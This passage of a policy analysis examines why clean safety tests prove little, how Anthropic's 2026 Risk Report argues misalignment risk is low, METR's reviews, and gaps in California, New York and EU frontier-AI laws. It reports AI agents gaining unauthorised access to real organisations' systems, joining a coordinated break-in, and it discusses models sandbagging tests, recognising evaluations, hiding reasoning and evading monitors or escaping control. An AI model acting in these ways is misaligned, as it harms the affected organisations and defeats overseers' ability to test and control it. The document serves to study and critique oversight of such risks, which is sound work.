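If a tester asks a model for help making a nerve agent and gets working instructions, that one answer proves the model can give them. A thousand refusals would prove much less, because the next request might succeed.

If a model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test requests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%, but has no grounds for promising a lower rate. This assumes that every request has the same unknown chance, p, of getting a dangerous answer, and that the requests are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers is then (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A model that fails on average once in every thousand requests would still have about a 37% chance of a perfect score.

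As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n, so 1,000 clean tests are consistent with any rate from zero to 0.3%. If a popular model received ten million similar requests, it might give no dangerous answers or as many as 30,000. A company would need about 30 million clean tests to show that it should expect at most one failure in those ten million requests.

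Most people could not turn a dangerous answer into a weapon, so 30,000 such answers would lead to fewer than 30,000 disasters. The calculation still shows why a company cannot honestly guarantee that its filters will block every dangerous answer.

### When a clean result is worth even less

The bound of 0.3% is optimistic because it depends on assumptions that rarely hold. Testers often write a few dozen basic requests and vary the wording. If 1,000 tests come from 20 templates, and all the versions of a template pass or fail together, the tester effectively has only 20 results, and the bound rises to about 14%.

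Attackers also don't send requests at random, and they need only one method that works, so a filter's average failure rate matters little to them. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past the filter, a tester who tries 1,000 random phrasings has a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker who uses a computer to try 100,000 has a 63% chance, and can then reuse the successful phrasing or post it online.

Testers can also miss some of a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Retraining on a small dataset may restore the knowledge, and users may be able to supply the missing information in their prompts. A tester who tries neither could mistake a temporary inability for a permanent one. The Forum also warns that safeguards that work separately can have weaknesses when combined, and reports that developers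 have only begun to explore how to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests.

Models that recognise tests are a worse problem, because running more tests doesn't help. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, clean results show only how it behaves when it has that suspicion, however many tests are run.

All of this depends on someone looking at the right records. In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The office of US Representative Casar asked whether the company could affirm "that these three incidents are the only ones".

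Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search missed a set of transcripts and that staff found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. This scan provides much better evidence than the first search, though it relies on one Claude model to judge others.

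Anthropic had also drawn too firm a conclusion about the causes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

Test conditions can greatly change the result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is about one run in five, compared with three incidents in Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts. The two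 counts involve different kinds of incident and partly different models, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who had used the failure rate in Anthropic's tests to predict the rate in AISI's would have greatly underestimated it.

### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, tries to draw a conclusion about catastrophic risk from this kind of evidence. It deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and covers models up to 15 July. They include "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic uses only internally.

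The misalignment section has the most formal argument, which Mowshowitz goes through claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for Claude. The computation must also be able to influence what the model does, but it doesn't have to be observable.

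Anthropic then sorts naturally arising misalignment into what it already knows about and two unknown kinds. Pervasive misalignment appears across many situations, so tests should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in narrow circumstances that tests might miss. For each kind, Anthropic in effect multiplies three quantities:

> risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

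Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. Anthropic fills them in with judgements:

| Claim | What it concerns | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong "covert capabilities", meaning they can secretly get around oversight | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
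| 4 | Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that nobody has noticed | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is good enough | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low |

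Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, and Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims fail if it is false. If models cannot scheme in secret, the absence of visible scheming is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models do badly when tested on reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. But a model with strong covert capabilities might do badly on those tests on purpose.

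Claim 3 shows the effect most clearly. Anthropic supports the claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, how it trained its current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says that each line of evidence alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely".

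Combining them this way works if the four are largely independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line of evidence has a 20% chance of missing a real problem. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss it is only 0.16%. Adding a 10% chance that the model can hide the problem from all four at once raises that to just over 10%, more than sixty times as high. Three of Anthropic's four lines rely at least partly on people noticing bad behaviour, so a shared failure is a serious possibility.

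The evidence from earlier models has also become weaker. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in April, Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessor. The August report also discloses that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misalignment.

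Anthropic supports Claim 5 by arguing that a misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would catch at least one. If monitors catch 5% of attempts, a model that tries 60 times has a 95% chance of being caught, while one that tries three times has a 14% chance. So the claim is reasonable for slow sabotage but much weaker for a single well-chosen act. Mowshowitz adds that catastrophic misbehaviour may look much like the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

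Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that Anthropic's alignment tests would reliably expose a misaligned model, but suggests that this isn't yet critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Both points can be true. If someone initially thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests would catch half of such models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the tests would catch only one in twenty, a clean result lowers it only to 1.9%, so the chance is still low almost entirely because it was low before the tests.

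### "Very low", "low" and what the words leave out

Anthropic has used much the same terms for its misalignment ratings since *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025, by Bowman and colleagues | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, by Anthropic | Very low, but not negligible |
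| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, by Anthropic | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by Anthropic | Very low |
| August 2026 | Models up to 15 July, by Anthropic | Low |

Readers can tell the direction of the change but not its size. One reader might take a "low" risk of catastrophe to mean one in a hundred, and another one in a hundred thousand. Anthropic itself first described the risk as "low" in the summary of the June system card and "very low" in the body, then had to correct the summary. Rough numbers would be uncertain, but readers could at least compare them with the risks they accept elsewhere.

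Anthropic thought the eight claims would have justified another "very low" rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company chose "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz considers "low" right and points out that Claim 8 requires it anyway, because the total risk can't be very low if the risk from engineered misalignment alone is low.

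Anthropic lists four main limitations:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which would undermine Claim 1.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, so experience with earlier models may mislead.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

These disclosures are good because each identifies a premise that could fail. But Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. Raising the final rating by one step is a rough way to account for four doubts that could all be justified at once, especially since a model with strong covert capabilities would probably also be good at recognising tests.

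The misalignment section also excludes risks from future models, except where today's models might corrupt their successors. It covers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code and escaping Anthropic's control, but leaves out "honest mistakes" and sloppy code. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a side effect of agents pursuing another goal, and that such side effects can corrupt safety research as badly as deliberate sabotage.

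A report on models' goals can reasonably exclude mistakes, since they call for a different remedy. But the exclusion can mislead a reader who takes the rating as the total risk from models acting on their own, because that total includes mistakes.

The report's section on weapons shows how an unnoticed fault can undermine an earlier rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on a large set of contractors' conversations with its models. Anthropic did not know about this gap when it wrote its February report. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

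### What METR could see and say

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its disclosures about its own work are often as informative as its verdicts. It examined the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March (METR, 2026) and published a review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research in May (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered misalignment in the August report, and METR covered automated research separately in November.

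| Review in 2026 | Evidence beyond the public report | Limits that METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | METR had measured the model's abilities for other purposes, not for this review |
| May, automated research | Further non-public material, plus evidence from the March review | Anthropic was still changing its report, so METR prepared an updated review |
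| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | "Relatively lightweight", based on that report alone; Anthropic could veto publication |
| November, automated research | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

In the May review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This does not mean METR found the risk to be high, since an evaluator can reject an argument and still think its conclusion is probably true.

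Mowshowitz notes that METR did something similar in October, when it questioned the method behind the misalignment rating but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic made no redactions. Its feedback led METR to make small wording changes and improve some of its methodology, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly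 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03, so the public wording sounded more certain than the private text. The other measurements were also hard to interpret. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, but on an index of general ability Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead.

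Access has improved since the summer. On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The October review came out five days later but still followed the older terms.

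Evaluators' better access did not give the public much more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. METR also admitted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

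Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat a METR review as a certificate of safety, but they don't show that its findings are too lenient. METR has twice publicly told Anthropic that its argument or wording was too confident.

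METR's reviews are also limited in scope. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, shows that METR excluded the indirect undermining of human control. The assessment covered AI agents in use inside the companies during those two months, so its findings provide little evidence about any later model.

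How to interpret AISI's results also depends on which version of the model it tested. The institute ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The nine bad runs therefore show how the model behaved without that protection, but they don't give a failure rate for the product most customers use. A company that makes this distinction must also accept that a clean test of the protected product provides little evidence about a stolen copy or an internal version with the safeguards off.

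AISI reported the incident ten days before Anthropic published its Risk Report, but Anthropic did not release its own assessment of the transcripts until 23 October. Readers of the August rating therefore did not have Anthropic's analysis of some of the most relevant evidence about Mythos 5.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Since safety is hard to prove, a company has to decide what to do when its tests are inconclusive. It can wait for proof that a model is dangerous, or it can add safeguards as soon as it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra.

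A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. To rule this out for Astra, OpenAI would have to show that the model could do neither, even with good tools and skilled prompting. After a few days of tests and consultation with experts, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule this out, and announced its conclusion the next day.

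OpenAI did not initially claim that Astra had reached the Critical level, but it still paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was at that level. If it had waited for that finding, staff could have worked with the model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

The case for acting early depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost a company $10 million in delays, while leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $1 billion in expected damage. The safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%.

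The phrase "we cannot rule it out" hides how worried a company is, because it is equally true whether the probability is 2% or 90%. A company could also repeat it indefinitely without ever admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI avoided this by publishing a firmer finding less than a month later. It would help if companies gave a date for the next assessment whenever they used the phrase.

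Anthropic was slower to act on its doubts about automated research. It wrote in the private August report that a doubling in the pace of progress was plausible, and METR reached a similar view, but Anthropic did not treat the threshold as met until November. Under a rule like the one OpenAI applied to Astra, that admission would have triggered Anthropic's plans about three months earlier.

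## What do laws and technical standards exclude or disclaim?

When a company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, it applies a rule it wrote itself. Laws in California, New York and the European Union give some of these rules legal force and also cover certain harms that companies had left out. But legislators left out a good deal too, and none of these laws or the main technical standards sets a numerical limit on how much risk a company may take.

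### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. If the developer of such a model had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI policy, contains the definition on which most of these duties depend. A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the harm has to meet three conditions:

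- More than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion.
- The harm comes from a single incident, and the developer's work with the model materially contributes to it.
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

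The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists several of these exemptions among the amendments.

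The law's threshold for harm is much lower than OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars, but its list of conduct is narrower than it looks. The law covers a model that helps a person with weapons of mass destruction, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model as an expert adviser, approved every step and shut down a hospital network, killing 60 patients, the attack would probably fall outside the definition. A truck bomb built with a model's help would probably fall outside it too, because conventional explosives are not on the list. A prosecutor might argue that a jailbroken model is evading its developer's control, but that wording better describes an escaped model than one that does what its user asks.

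Political and mass persuasion is not on the list at all.

### Three harms under the California definition

Suppose a biology dropout follows a model's detailed instructions, makes a pathogen and releases it on a train, killing 200 people. The definition was written for cases like this, but it excludes information that was already public. The main dispute would therefore be whether the instructions were public. The exclusion would cover a textbook page that the model copied out, but probably not a working procedure that it put together from scattered facts. Another AI model does not count as a public source, so the exclusion would not apply just because a rival's model had released the same information.

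Suppose a popular chatbot tells people the wrong dose of a medicine, and a thousand of them die over two years, each after a separate conversation. The deaths are twenty times the legal threshold, but they did not come from a single incident, as the definition requires. Even if one faulty update had caused all thousand deaths on the same day, the harm would still fall outside the definition, because careless medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct it covers.

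The act does not define "incident", which could matter a lot for crimes made up of many small acts. If an AI agent stole $1,000 from each of 1.5 million bank accounts, the $1.5 billion loss would count as catastrophic only if the thefts were treated as a single incident, since each theft alone would be far too small to qualify.

In the last case, a federal agency uses a model in a lawful military operation and kills 80 civilians by mistake. The exclusion for federal activity applies. If the operation were unlawful, the exclusion would not apply, but the harm would still have to involve one of the three kinds of conduct.

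This exclusion probably limits California's law less than it seems to, since a state has little power to regulate lawful federal activity anyway. It also covers only the risk from that activity, so the developer must still consider whether other customers could use the same model to make a weapon. Separately from its definition of risk, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so such a contract could relieve the developer of a duty it would otherwise have.

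### The incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 requires developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow these definitions are.

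| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results | Does not qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Does not qualify. The damage was far below the legal bar |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results | Does not qualify. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but without known injuries |
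| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable. The test was for hacking and not deception, but the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning |

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The outlet also reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident voluntarily.

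The Assembly's analysis explains part of this result. Legislators had narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to include only those that cause harm. That spares companies from reporting every alarming test result, but it makes little sense for stolen weights. If a thief copies a model that can help make a biological weapon, this clause does not require the developer to report the theft until somebody is hurt, when the warning is much less useful.

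*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants a stricter law too, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. The companies deserve credit for coming forward, but under a voluntary system the public has no way to count the incidents that companies don't disclose.

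SB 53 leaves companies' duties under other laws intact, so an incident that nobody had to report can still lead to a lawsuit. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces a lawsuit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents.

Large developers also have to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential, and the act exempts them from public records requests. SB 53 requires no public report on a model that only staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because that duty begins when a company makes a model available to others.

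### Honest mistakes and false statements

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

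Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and this is wrong. If staff had seen test results that showed the opposite, the company did not act in good faith. If they sincerely believed the announcement but had tested only a version of the model that refused every dangerous question, their belief was probably not reasonable. If they had used the best available methods and missed an ability that nobody knew how to bring out, the exception should protect the company.

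That is a sensible rule, given how hard it is to prove that a model lacks an ability. It also gives a company a legal reason to test well, because good tests are the best evidence that its statement was reasonable. The rule might also encourage companies to write vaguely.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The act does not define how to count violations, so a company that skipped the same required test on ten models might face one penalty or ten.

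The law bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about its model's catastrophic risk would break the law but face no penalty under that clause, though other laws might still apply.

The act barely limits a company's right to change its framework. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it does not need anyone's approval or have to give advance notice. So it can still weaken its framework shortly before releasing a risky model and justify the change afterward.

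SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights, but it does not require those approaches to be good. A company that sets a reckless threshold and sticks to it has complied with its framework. The legislators declared that they intended to create more transparency, that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, and that smaller companies' models might need further legislation later.

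### New York's changes to the California model

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, with the same exclusions, so the three harms above have the same status under both laws.

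| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how the company "handles" the same ten topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company learns enough to reasonably believe there was one |
| Schedule for summaries of internal risks | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Three months, or another schedule the regulator agrees to |
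| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. It also defines a developer as a person or nongovernmental organisation, so it would not cover a government that trained its own model. Private parties cannot sue a company for violating the act, and a company accused of causing harm can still argue that someone else was responsible.

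The shorter deadline would not have helped in the Hugging Face case, because New York copied California's four kinds of incident. But the state gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could ask for more information about near misses without waiting for the legislature. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they pay the costs of running the regulatory system.

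### Washington's attempts to override the states

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

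Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

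The two drafts show that federal override would not necessarily leave the public with less protection. A federal law like the Senate draft could remove California's disclosure rules and still be stricter on the most important point, because SB 53 gives the state no power to stop a release. If an override replaced those rules with nothing comparable, the frameworks would become voluntary promises again.

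SB 53 remains in force for now. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance worldwide.

### The European Union's longer list

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead of catastrophic risk. It means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The Act presumes that a model may pose such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's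 threshold.

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. It also excludes AI systems and models made solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. These research exclusions could apply to a model that a company never intends to sell, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

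The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it still has to comply with the Act in some other way. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a policy for an imaginary developer. The policy always covers four systemic risks:

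- cyber offence, which includes making it much easier for people to carry out attacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

This list covers two of the gaps in California's definition: mass persuasion and cyberattacks directed by people. OpenAI had removed mass persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

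The developer then has to consider whether its model poses other systemic risks. METR's examples include threats to critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, economic security and animal welfare. The developer chooses which of these to analyse by asking whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities, how many people they could affect, how fast they would develop and whether anyone could undo the damage.

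| Harm | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen made with a model's help kills 200 people | Covered | Covered by one of the four listed risks |
| Wrong medical advice kills 1,000 people separately | Not covered | Possibly covered, if the company selects it as a further risk |
| Lawful use by the US military kills 80 civilians | Excluded | Military use is excluded, though the company must still assess a model it sells in the EU |

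The second row depends heavily on the company's judgement. It could argue that weaker chatbots also give bad medical advice, so the risk is not specific to its advanced model. It could equally argue that people trust the advanced model more and so follow its bad advice more often. The duty to consider other risks is valuable because it forces the company to look for them, but it does not determine which risks the company must identify.

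A company can narrow even a listed risk when it turns that risk into thresholds. In METR's example, the weapons threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get. Both arguments are reasonable, but a company that followed them could discuss all four kinds of weapon and require safeguards for only two. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe these thresholds and that the safeguards METR suggests may not be sufficient.

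The Code also exempts a company from its security goal for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption's scope therefore depends on what other developers release. As public models improve, it will cover increasingly dangerous models, even though the logic is sound for any single model.

### What the standards leave to the company

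SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. Two of the best known are the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year. Neither specifies how much risk a company should accept.

NIST's framework is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It expressly does not prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear. A developer that accepts a 1% chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe and one that accepts only a one-in-a-million chance could both follow the framework's process faithfully. NIST does advise organisations to stop development and deployment safely when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks, but it leaves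 each organisation to decide when this advice applies.

NIST had good reason not to set a limit. It wrote the framework for every kind of organisation and AI system, from a hospital's scheduling software to a frontier model, and no single limit could suit them all. But that breadth makes it a weak foundation for a safety framework about mass casualties, where the public would want to know the limit.

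ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation oversees its AI. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify that its management system meets the standard. The certificate does not establish that a particular model is safe. The organisation sets its own risk criteria and can omit controls on the standard's list if it justifies doing so.

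For example, a company could decide that it is acceptable for 5% of jailbreak attempts to succeed, record that decision, train its staff, measure the rate each month and correct any increase. An auditor might find this system very well run without assessing whether 5% is low enough. That rate is surely too high for a model that can help make a pathogen.

Anthropic lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among the certifications that provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That is fair if "validation" means that an auditor checked how the company manages risk, but a casual reader could easily take it as a judgement on the Claude models. xAI makes the weaker claim that it "references" both standards and evaluates them in its annual reviews, which does not commit it to meeting either.

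### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic says that policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

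| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Main commitments | Regular risk reports, plans for each threshold, and delays in certain competitive situations | Assessing models against tiers of capability, mitigating the risks, protecting model weights and responding to incidents |
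| Changes | Anthropic promises to publish them by the day they take effect | SB 53 requires publication and a justification within 30 days |
| Likely result of a breach | Public criticism, and possibly an internal investigation | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California |

The compliance framework covers more kinds of harm than the voluntary policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. This is good evidence that regulation can widen a company's commitments. It also suggests that persuasion, which Anthropic once left out as poorly understood, could be assessed.

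But some of Anthropic's most far-reaching promises are in the voluntary document. For example, its policy requires it to delay its next model if it has a clear lead in automated AI research. If the compliance framework does not include the same promise, California probably could not penalise a decision not to delay as a failure to follow the framework. It could penalise Anthropic for skipping an assessment of cyberattacks that the compliance framework required.

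The voluntary policy still has some legal weight, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer claims, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it announced that it had completed a safeguard when it had not. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it sincerely and changed its mind later.

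Keeping two documents lets a company set ambitious public goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. But the better-known document is not necessarily the enforceable one, so readers have to check which of the two contains the promise they care about. OpenAI's two documents are harder to separate, because its legal document builds on its older Preparedness Framework. California might therefore argue that some of the older framework's promises are binding too.

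xAI instead rewrote its only framework in the language of the European Code. The new version commits xAI to proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. That is a firmer rule than most companies have, and it covers models that never leave the building. xAI must also identify the attackers that its security is meant to stop, including insiders, some of whom Anthropic's security standard leaves out. But xAI decides for itself what counts as acceptable. The new version also softens xAI's old promise to shut down a dangerous system temporarily, which is now only something it "may" do.

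## What do companies tell investors and courts about the limits of their safety work?

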